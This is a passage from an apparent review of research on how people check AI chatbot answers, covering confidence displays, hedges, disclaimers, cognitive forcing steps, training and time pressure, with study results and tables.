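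Without a display, people have to judge the model's confidence from its writing. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people on Prolific explanations from three older models and asked them how likely the models' answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Their estimates improved when the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence.

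### Hedged wording

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 online workers eight medical questions. Of these, 290 saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and the rest had no AI. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". These participants agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (74.8% versus 80.9%) and gave more correct answers (72.8% versus 63.9%). They also reported searching the web for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear,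 but" had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. Participants probably did better because the hedges made them more cautious in general, which helps when half the answers are wrong. With a more accurate assistant, the same caution would lead people to reject more correct answers. In the real conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users were only slightly more likely to question hedged answers than others.

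### Scores for answers, steps and words

An answer usually contains several claims, some less certain than others. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed scores help people find the doubtful ones. They recruited 192 US adults on Prolific who had at least basic familiarity with data analysis and did not have medical jobs. Participants were asked eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had written the answers in advance, and four were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer, some of which were broken or irrelevant, or use a Google search box beside it.

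The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four versions:

- **No display:** the answer and its links.
- **Whole answer:** a bar with one percentage, which the model had given as its own uncertainty.
- **Steps:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with percentages based on the model's own estimates for each part.
- **Words:** red shading based on word probabilities, darker for more uncertain words. Participants could choose how uncertain a word had to be before the shading appeared.

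In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group with no display.

| Measure | No display | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | No clear change | 31.8%* | No clear change |
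| Searched the web | 34.2% | No clear change | 24.7%* | No clear change |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

Colouring single words raised people's agreement with the AI by nearly six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the colours did not help people tell them apart. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level scores reassure people. This may be because an answer with a few red words looks safe everywhere else. But a false claim can consist entirely of predictable words. One of the wrong answers was that spironolactone is an FDA-approved acne drug, supported by plausible sentences about hormones.

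The step scores left agreement almost unchanged but greatly reduced checking. Participants who saw them were also more likely to say they had based their answer on the AI (74.3%, compared with 67.5% without a display). Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the scores in place of outside checks. The diagram could instead have reduced checking, since it set out arguments on both sides and may have looked like a finished evaluation. No group saw the diagram without the percentages, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

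The comparison between words and steps has a similar problem. The word scores came from probabilities and appeared as colours, while the step scores came from the model's own estimates and appeared in a diagram. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice, but the level of detail may therefore not explain all of the difference.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People who saw scores for steps or whole answers were less confident in their own answers, but not significantly more or less accurate. The questions may have been too hard. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

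### Did the displays point to the errors?

The whole-answer scores were useful because they were generally higher for wrong answers. They showed uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% on the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% on three of the four right ones. If the percentage is the chance that a yes-or-no answer is wrong, a score above 50% means the opposite answer is more likely. Someone who reversed every answer with a score above 50%, without checking anything, would have got at least five of the eight questions right, or 62.5%. Participants who saw these scores averaged 61.7%, although they also had links and a search engine.

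The scores don't seem to have much affected which answers people looked up. Participants with whole-answer scores said their own web searches informed 51.2% of their decisions when the AI was wrong and 39.7% when it was right. That difference was statistically significant, but participants with no display reported a similar pattern, at 57.0% and 48.3%. Those without a display may have noticed for themselves that some answers looked doubtful.

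The step scores had a clearer effect. People who saw them searched the web for 33.9% of wrong answers but 15.7% of right ones. Those with no display searched for 34.2% of all answers, with no significant difference between right and wrong ones. The step scores therefore seem to have mostly reduced searches about right answers, so the overall fall in checking is less worrying than it looks.

Links showed the same pattern less strongly. People with step scores opened a link for 20.4% of wrong answers and 11.8% of right ones. (Both rates are below the overall 31.8% in the table, probably because they come from a different statistical model.) They made fewer unnecessary searches, but they did not search for more of the wrong answers, and they rejected only 48.1% of wrong answers, almost the same as the 48.3% without a display. People with word colouring did not check right and wrong answers at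 significantly different rates.

Finding errors this way becomes harder as assistants improve. Suppose a display flags three-quarters of wrong answers and a quarter of right ones. If half of the answers are wrong, as in this experiment, three in four flagged answers are wrong. If 2 in 100 are wrong, the same display flags about 26 answers in every 100, and only about one in 17 of those is wrong. An analyst who checks the flagged answers will find most of them right and may stop paying attention to the flags.

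### What people think "confidence" means

People need to know what a confidence score measures to use it well. For *When Should I Trust This?*, published in October 2026, researchers interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs with confidence labels and percentages. The interviewees wanted this information, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high", but they disagreed about what the information meant. Some changed their interpretation during the interview.

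Suppose a market summary with twelve claims is marked "85% confident". By the interviewees' various interpretations, this could mean:

- there is an 85% chance that the summary is correct
- about ten of its twelve claims are correct
- 85% of it comes from the cited source

One interviewee took a high confidence score to mean that the assistant had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Another wanted to use the score to decide how much research to do. The same score could therefore lead one person to check less and another to check more.

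In May 2025, the researchers also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. Fourteen of them (1.4%) said they always verified its answers, and 39 said they never did. By comparison, 40% of workers told Resume Now that they review AI output every time. The researchers' question was probably stricter, because it asked about seven separate steps, from searching online to consulting an expert, and few people would take all seven every time.

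About eight in ten respondents had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Their most common reasons for checking an answer were to make sure of it for themselves (58.5%) and to make sure before sharing it (52.2%), while 38.9% checked because the stakes were high. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure, and 59% said the same for everyday questions. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer, and searching online was one of the most common.

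An experiment in June 2025 tested how confidence marks and sources affect people's impressions. Each of 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it had no indicator or one of five designs. Two designs labelled confidence as high or low, one more prominently than the other. A third gave a percentage, either 85% or 30%. The last two showed source icons, and one of them also had a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

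On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence mark at 3.77 on average and those with a low-confidence mark at 3.62, which is still above the midpoint of 3. Right answers were also rated about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones (3.77 and 3.62). The marks affected ratings of right and wrong answers similarly, so a high-confidence mark made wrong answers seem more accurate too.

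The differences in trust between the designs disappeared when the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Trust fell sharply if the answer was wrong, especially if the assistant had expressed confidence in it. If an assistant shows 85% confidence in wrong answers, people may therefore learn to ignore its scores, including any that are accurate.

The experiment did not measure checking. Participants saw only a screenshot, with no source to open and no decision to make, so the marks could still affect what people do even though they had only small effects on participants' impressions. The interviews suggest one way that confidence marks could reduce checking, but interviews with eight young people can't show how common that is.

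### Checking with the assistant or elsewhere

A display of uncertainty may make someone want to check an answer, but they still have to choose where to check it. Asking the assistant to explain its answer is often the quickest option. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) compared this with checking information sources, in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that cues such as "I'm not sure…" motivate people to verify responses, and they found positive effects on user experience.

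People who checked answers through the assistant's own explanation reported less trust and reliance than those who checked information sources, but they found the process more seamless. This is a problem for designers who assume the most convenient check will also leave people most comfortable with the answer.

The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which people who saw only an AI explanation trusted the AI more and accepted more of its wrong entries. The kind of explanation may account for the difference. Irons and colleagues told their model to justify every entry, whereas an explanation that follows a display of uncertainty may draw attention to the answer's weak points. People who look at a source may also become more trusting because the source confirms the answer.

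Lower reliance is useful only when the answer is wrong, so these reports don't show which kind of check finds more errors. If the analyst's assistant has misread a forecast as last year's sales, its explanation may repeat the mistake, but the industry report would reveal it. Asisof and colleagues also stress that people need basic expertise to check efficiently and avoid overreliance. An analyst who doesn't know the difference between commercial and residential heat pumps might not notice that the report's table covers the wrong type.

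### When a display leads to a check

A display of uncertainty can prompt people to check an AI answer, take the place of a check, or only make them less confident. The effect seems to depend on whether the display gives people a specific doubt to resolve. An analyst who sees "Uncertainty: 55%" has a reason to be careful but doesn't know what to look up. A diagram with a score for every argument can make the evaluation look complete already. An analyst who reads a note that a €4.2 billion figure might be a forecast can check this in the industry report.

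Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, found that people relied less on AI predictions when they saw uncertainty due to gaps in knowledge or to randomness in the data, and that randomness had the stronger effect. But checking helps mainly with gaps in knowledge. The analyst can look up last year's heat pump sales but not how a mild winter will affect next year's. If a display doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty, people may look for an answer that doesn't exist.

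*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), an early study, tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers who used an AI tool that suggested code. One kind marked the tokens with the lowest probability, and the other marked the tokens that a separate model predicted programmers were most likely to edit. Highlighting the likely edits led to faster work and more targeted changes, which showed the value of marking things that people can act on. Participants also asked for explanations of the highlights to help them find the underlying bugs.

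In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to long written answers. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each reviewed two AI-written texts before handing them to an imaginary teammate. They had to make exactly five checks per text, using Wikipedia, an AI model or their own knowledge. In one text, every sentence had a label showing low, medium or high support. For the other, the U-Lens system listed specific doubtful points in order of priority, with reasons each might be wrong and a suggested way to check it.

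| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on points without an error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |

The improvement in verdicts could be due to chance, but the fall in wasted checks is unlikely to be. Thirteen participants said U-Lens pointed out details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a person's birthplace. People miss errors in such details when they check only what looks odd.

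People who looked in the right place did not always recognise the error. With U-Lens, nearly every check was on a real error, so nearly every wrong verdict meant that someone had accepted one. The figures imply that participants accepted more than a quarter of the errors they checked. The study required everyone to make five checks, so it doesn't show whether U-Lens would lead busy workers to check at all.

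Marking specific parts of an answer can also draw attention away from the rest. Six participants worried that they were reading in fragments or losing sight of the text as a whole, and one did not read the unmarked parts very carefully. If the display doesn't mark an error, people may be less likely to find it than they would be with no display.

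## Warnings, delays and required steps

Uncertainty displays mark some answers as more doubtful than others, but many AI companies and employers use methods that treat every answer alike. They post a notice that the AI can make mistakes, add a warning to each answer, or require an extra step before the user can see or accept an answer. Researchers call this extra step cognitive forcing because it is meant to make people think.

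None of these measures shows the analyst which of the 100 figures to check. If a notice led the analyst to check 60 figures at random instead of 50, the ten extra checks would include one more wrong figure on average, and the analyst would have a 60% chance of catching it. A general measure can do better only if people who look more closely can tell right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise it makes them less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

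### Standing notices

ChatGPT's standard notice is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. The students then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answers. They switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it.

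The trial was too small to rule out that the notice halved or doubled the odds of a switch. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier judge-advisor research. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it. Office workers who trust their assistant might react differently.

The researchers also designed the cases so that both diagnoses were plausible. The trial therefore shows whether the notice made students less willing to take advice, but not whether it helped them catch errors.

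People may not read a notice that is always on the screen. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found disclaimers ineffective among 52 mostly young and technically literate respondents, but the study relied on their own ratings of trust and correctness and did not record whether they noticed the disclaimer.

### Warnings beside an answer

A warning in the answer itself is harder to miss, but chatbots now seldom include one, at least in answers about health. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that tested models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. Only 1% of the outputs from 2025 included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical guidance.

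The experiment by Knor and colleagues tested whether such warnings make people want to check. It was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of an example at random to find out how each one affects people's choices. The 1,417 participants, all in Germany, considered AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections. The answers differed in their disclaimers, cited sources, truthfulness and topic, which made 108 possible combinations. Because the features varied independently, the effect of a disclaimer is a simple difference, averaged over all the other features:

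*Effect of a disclaimer* = probability of choosing to verify with it − probability of choosing to verify without it

Knor and colleagues found no significant increase in how often people chose to verify an answer when it came with a disclaimer or cited sources. The answer's truthfulness and topic did affect that choice. Highly credible sources made people less likely to verify, regardless of how much they trusted those sources.

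The researchers conclude that cues to verify may make people less critical. The result for credible sources supports this, but the result for disclaimers suggests only that they have little effect. The experiment also measured intentions to verify rather than actual checks. Disclaimers could have even less effect on real checks, because choosing to verify an answer in a survey takes a moment, while opening an industry report and finding the right table takes ten minutes.

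*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on several ways to make people examine AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, researchers tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false claims it had written. People became more sceptical of AI in general, but the false claims influenced them about as much as before.

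### A more favourable result for disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two other measures. They recruited 400 US adults on Prolific and asked each of them to answer two difficult five-option logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar.

Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time. On the jars, it ranged from far too low to far too high. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions:

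- **Plain advice:** a recommended answer with an explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** the same advice, followed by a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.
- **Highlighting:** the same advice, with low-probability words in red or pink.
- **Implied answer:** an argument that supported an answer without stating it. For the jars, the advice left out the last step of the calculation.

The table leaves out cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice. For the jars, "better" advice was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and any movement towards the advice counts as following it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain advice.

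| Measure | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Logic: followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
| Jars: followed better advice | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67%* |
| Jars: followed advice that was no better | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57%* |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong. Neither of its two effects was significant alone, but the ratio between the two rates rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62. The ratio was also higher with highlighting (1.35) and implied answers (1.54), but those increases could be due to chance. On the jars, no measure raised the ratio significantly.

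This evidence is fragile because Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons, and about two would be statistically significant by chance even if nothing worked. The accuracy of people's final answers did not differ significantly between the groups. On the jars, the disclaimer made people move less towards the advice on average, but did not make them significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

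The researchers had also asked participants not to use outside sources, so people who saw the reminder to verify could only reread and think again. That may explain the difference between the tasks. A logic question contains everything needed to find the flaw in a bad argument, but thinking longer can't show how many jellybeans are hidden in the middle of a jar. Checking the €4.2 billion heat pump figure is more like the jellybean task, because an analyst who reacts to a warning by rereading the answer might notice that the growth rate doesn't fit, but would not discover that the figure is a forecast.

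### Delays

The best-known test of cognitive forcing predates ChatGPT. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

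In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, in one version with a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs added a step:

- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** it appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- **Answer first:** it appeared after the person had made a choice, which they could then change.

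These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

| Measure | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did much better than that on the same questions, so wrong suggestions still did a lot of harm.

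Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy over all the questions. Since three-quarters of the AI's suggestions were right, the averages imply that people answered about 72% of the questions with right suggestions correctly with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. That drop could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI were wrong one time in 20, the same rates would give 69% correct answers with the ordinary designs and 65% with forcing.

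The experiment can't show that a delay works by itself, because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. Participants who waited could also use the time to study a photograph and form their own view. An analyst who waits 30 seconds for a market figure has nothing comparable to look at and may read email instead. For 100 figures, the delays would total 50 minutes, enough time for five proper checks.

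Average ratings of trust and preference in this study did not differ significantly between the ordinary and forcing designs, though researchers often cite it as evidence that people dislike the designs that protect them best. People who trusted and liked a system less did tend to perform better when its suggestions were wrong. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. An employer who adds such a step can therefore expect some complaints, but the averages don't suggest strong resistance.

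The benefit may also depend on the person. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing significantly improved the full decision of which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with, but only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. They and the other participants improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove.

### Answers that users have to work out

An implied answer requires more effort than a delay, because people have to work out what the AI is recommending. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, implied answers greatly reduced the number of people who followed bad advice about the jars, but they reduced the number who followed good advice almost as much. People were 6 percentage points more likely to follow better advice than advice that was no better when the advice was plain, and 10 points more likely when it was implied, but that improvement could easily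 be due to chance.

This group also spent nearly twice as long on advice about the jars as the group with plain advice, relative to the time people had spent on their first answer. Highlighting took extra time too, while the disclaimer, which had the best result on the logic questions, added little. Spending longer on the advice did not lead to better reliance on it.

People probably spent much of the extra time finishing the calculation rather than questioning it. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people ignored the advice because working it out didn't seem worth the effort. At work, people could also avoid the measure by asking the assistant for its answer.

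All three measures made the advice seem less helpful. People also could not reliably tell when they had used it well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

### A first answer or a required question

Asking people to answer first gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. Before asking about the size of the heat pump market, the analyst could multiply a rough guess at unit sales by an average price. If the estimate is €3–5 billion, an answer of €42 billion would stand out, but €4.2 billion would not, even if the figure in the report is €3.9 billion. A first answer therefore helps mainly with large errors, unless the person knows the subject well.

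The newer experiments don't show how much answering first helps with language models, because Bo and colleagues and Kıyak and colleagues had no group that skipped this step. Bo and colleagues point out that answering first may itself count as cognitive forcing. People who go straight to the assistant, as many do, might follow more wrong advice than their participants did.

When people have no first answer of their own, an interface can require them to think about how the AI approached the task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people on Prolific. Participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans had a planted fault, which carried over into the draft. One contained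 a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps.

Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who considered the what-if question. They also rejected sound work least often, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. But neither group differed significantly from the control group in how often it accepted faulty work, so this comparison doesn't show that a required question is better than none.

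A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups for accuracy in the opposite order, with the assumptions group last. Taken literally, it means the assumptions question cut the odds of a correct verdict by more than half compared with no question. Yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the two rankings as consistent, so they may have swapped the codes for right and wrong verdicts. If so, the question would have more than doubled the odds of a correct verdict.

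Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such questions could help. Some who had paid little attention to the source document went back to it to answer them. One had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start, then noticed that the plan assumed information the source didn't contain. The question led this person to check the draft against the source without marking any particular claim as doubtful. In the online experiment, though, everyone knew that good feedback could earn a bonus, so even the control group had a reason to look for faults.

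### Training and required review

Employers can also train people to check AI output, or require them to review it before they use it. A trial in Pakistan shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained people. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes how 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly gave some physicians sound advice and others advice with serious planted errors. Those who received the faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

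All the physicians in the trial originally reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done worse, or just as badly, so the trial doesn't show whether the training helped.

The content of the training probably matters. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people detected more errors in three kinds of task when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. Teaching the analyst that the assistant often mistakes forecasts for sales would give them something to look for, unlike a general warning that AI makes mistakes. The review also covers a field experiment that trained some Boston Consulting Group consultants to write prompts. That experiment measured the quality of their work and their reliance on AI, but not whether they checked its answers.

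Lawyers already have a professional duty to verify what they file, and courts have punished some who submitted invented citations. Even so, a database cited by Blanchard and colleagues listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by mid-May 2026. The duty doesn't stop every error, but the database can't show how many errors lawyers caught or how many more would have reached the courts without the duty.

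None of these studies compares how many errors staff at a real employer catch with and without training, or when review is compulsory and when it is optional. An employer could test this by introducing training or compulsory review in randomly chosen teams first, then auditing a sample of finished work from every team.

### Repeated exposure

There is no long-term evidence for any of these measures. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment saw four pieces of advice and typically finished in under ten minutes. Those in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took 15 minutes on average, and those in Ghosh and colleagues' about an hour. An analyst who gets 20 answers a week would see the same disclaimer about 1,000 times a year, mostly beside correct answers.

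People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, so Bo and colleagues suspect that disclaimers work best for new users or for tools that people use only occasionally. They suggest varying when warnings appear, or showing them only when errors are especially likely. The second option requires a way to predict when the assistant is likely to be wrong, which uncertainty displays also need. *The Transparency Trap* also calls for tests of whether people get used to disclaimers.

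Required steps are harder to ignore, but people can still complete them without thinking. The plant operators Bainbridge described filled in their logs without noticing what the numbers were. An analyst who has to enter an estimate before seeing each AI answer could similarly learn to type any plausible number, and the software would record the step as complete.

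## Time pressure, incentives and shared responsibility

Links, uncertainty displays and warnings all assume that the user has time to respond to them. An analyst with a client report due at five o'clock may not. In the earlier example, the analyst checked half of the 10 wrong figures and caught 3. A deadline could lower that number in several ways:

- **It raises the cost of a check.** Ten minutes with an industry report are ten minutes not spent finishing the slides. By the cost-benefit rule, the analyst should make fewer checks but keep the ones on the most doubtful or important figures, and each remaining check should work as well as before.
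- **It shortens the check.** The analyst opens as many reports but skims them. The number of checks stays the same, the detection rate falls, and the analyst may also reject some sound figures in haste.
- **It stops the analyst from deciding at all.** The analyst accepts whatever the assistant supplies. Acceptance rises for right and wrong answers alike, and even a five-second check with a calculator disappears, whether or not there is time for it.

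Counting the errors caught isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The analyst catches 1.5 errors on average if they check a quarter of the wrong figures instead of half, or if they still check half but find only 30% of the errors in them instead of 60%. The difference matters to a manager because setting aside an hour for checks would help people who check fewer figures or miss more errors when they check, but would do little for people who no longer consider whether to check.

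### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested deadlines and rewards. Their three preregistered experiments and a small online replication covered 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because a 10-cent ball would bring the total to $1.20.

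Participants with AI had a chat window running GPT-4o beside each of seven puzzles and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without AI. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, 14 points fewer (15 in the paper's abstract). These averages include puzzles for which people never opened the chat, which was a little less than half of them. When people did open it, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about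 half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they infer the lack of scrutiny from the answers people gave, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing also counts as having surrendered.

The low rate of rejection is still striking because a wrong answer to a puzzle like the bat-and-ball problem is so easy to check. The question contains everything needed, just as two market sizes are all an analyst needs to recalculate a growth rate. The experiments provide less evidence about checks that require a source, since participants had none to open.

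### What a 30-second limit changed

In the second experiment, all 485 participants had access to AI on every puzzle except one, which each person had to solve alone. Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 228 of them a 30-second countdown for each puzzle and counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer.

| Measure | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
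| Followed wrong advice after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved the puzzle without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Solved the puzzles with AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

The countdown made people worse at the puzzles but did not make them turn to the AI more or follow more of its wrong advice. It lowered accuracy by a similar amount whether the AI was right or wrong (p = 0.937 for the difference). People's rate of following right advice seems to have fallen more than their rate of following wrong advice, but that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.102).

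Time pressure therefore did not simply strengthen the AI's influence. Shaw and Nave do write that it increased surrender, based on a separate analysis that pools all the experiments. That analysis covers only cases in which people consulted the AI and it was wrong. Under time pressure, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 6.2% of these cases, about 12 points lower than without a time limit. They rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong in 13.8%, about 8 points higher. They adopted the AI's answer in the remaining 80% or so, compared with roughly 76% without a time limit.

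The published odds ratio of 3.19 compares adopting the wrong answer with correctly overriding it. It is high mainly because correct overrides became rare, not because adoption became much more common. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. Most of the lost correct overrides seem to have become failed attempts to correct the answer, which fits people cutting their checks short better than it fits people deciding not to check. People doubted the answer about as often but had too little time to work out the right one.

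Shaw and Nave also argue that accurate AI protects people from the effects of a deadline. On puzzles with right advice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% among people who used the chat at least twice, and from 51.5% to 34.0% among people who used it once or never. On puzzles with wrong advice, those who used the chat at least twice solved only 12.1% under the limit. People chose how much to use the AI, so some of these differences may come from existing differences between the people.

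### Ten minutes or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a task closer to writing a report, which takes longer than a puzzle and usually draws on several documents. They asked 393 US adults on Prolific to act as city council members and decide whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign leaflet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder, and had to explain their decision in an essay.

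Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, while people in pilot tests without a limit had taken about 20. The researchers also varied when participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot loaded with all the documents: in the first third of the time, throughout, in the last third or never. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for fabrications, writing errors and repetition.

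| When the AI was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

People given 10 minutes wrote the best essays when they had the AI from the start, while people given 30 minutes did best when they began alone. There is strong evidence that the effect of the AI's timing depends on the time available (p < 0.001), but parts of this reversal are less certain. With 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access scored significantly higher than those with late access, but not significantly higher than those without AI. With 30 minutes, direct comparisons of essay scores showed no significant differences.

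The records of which documents people opened are more direct evidence about checking. With 30 minutes, people who had the AI throughout opened 2.42 documents on average while writing, compared with 3.63 for people who had no AI. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 increased this number greatly for people who began without the AI, but only modestly for those who had it from the start. People who had the AI throughout were also worse at judging which documents were trustworthy, with 34.0% correct compared with 44.3% for those without AI.

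So a manager who extends a deadline may get little extra source reading from staff who began with an AI summary, because they may feel they already know what the documents contain. Among participants who had continuous AI access and 10 minutes, 26.0% said they had put the AI's text or ideas straight into the essay. With 30 minutes, this was no longer among the three most common approaches, while the share who said they used the AI to confirm facts or clear up uncertainties rose from 28.0% to 37.8%. The extra time apparently led some people to check, but they did so by asking the AI.

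The experiment doesn't show how many AI errors people would have caught, because Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests in which the chatbot misrepresented a document. Participants who skipped the originals may have missed arguments and context without taking in anything false. Skipping them would have done more harm if the chatbot had, for example, presented a forecast as last year's sales.

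### Earlier experiments disagree

The results are more complicated than researchers had reason to expect. People under time pressure tend to adjust less from the first information they see, which is often an AI's recommendation, so they could be expected to stay closer to that recommendation.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested the idea by asking people on Prolific to solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The rules and symptoms were on the screen, so participants could check any of the AI's recommendations. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A timer showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien, but participants could go over it.

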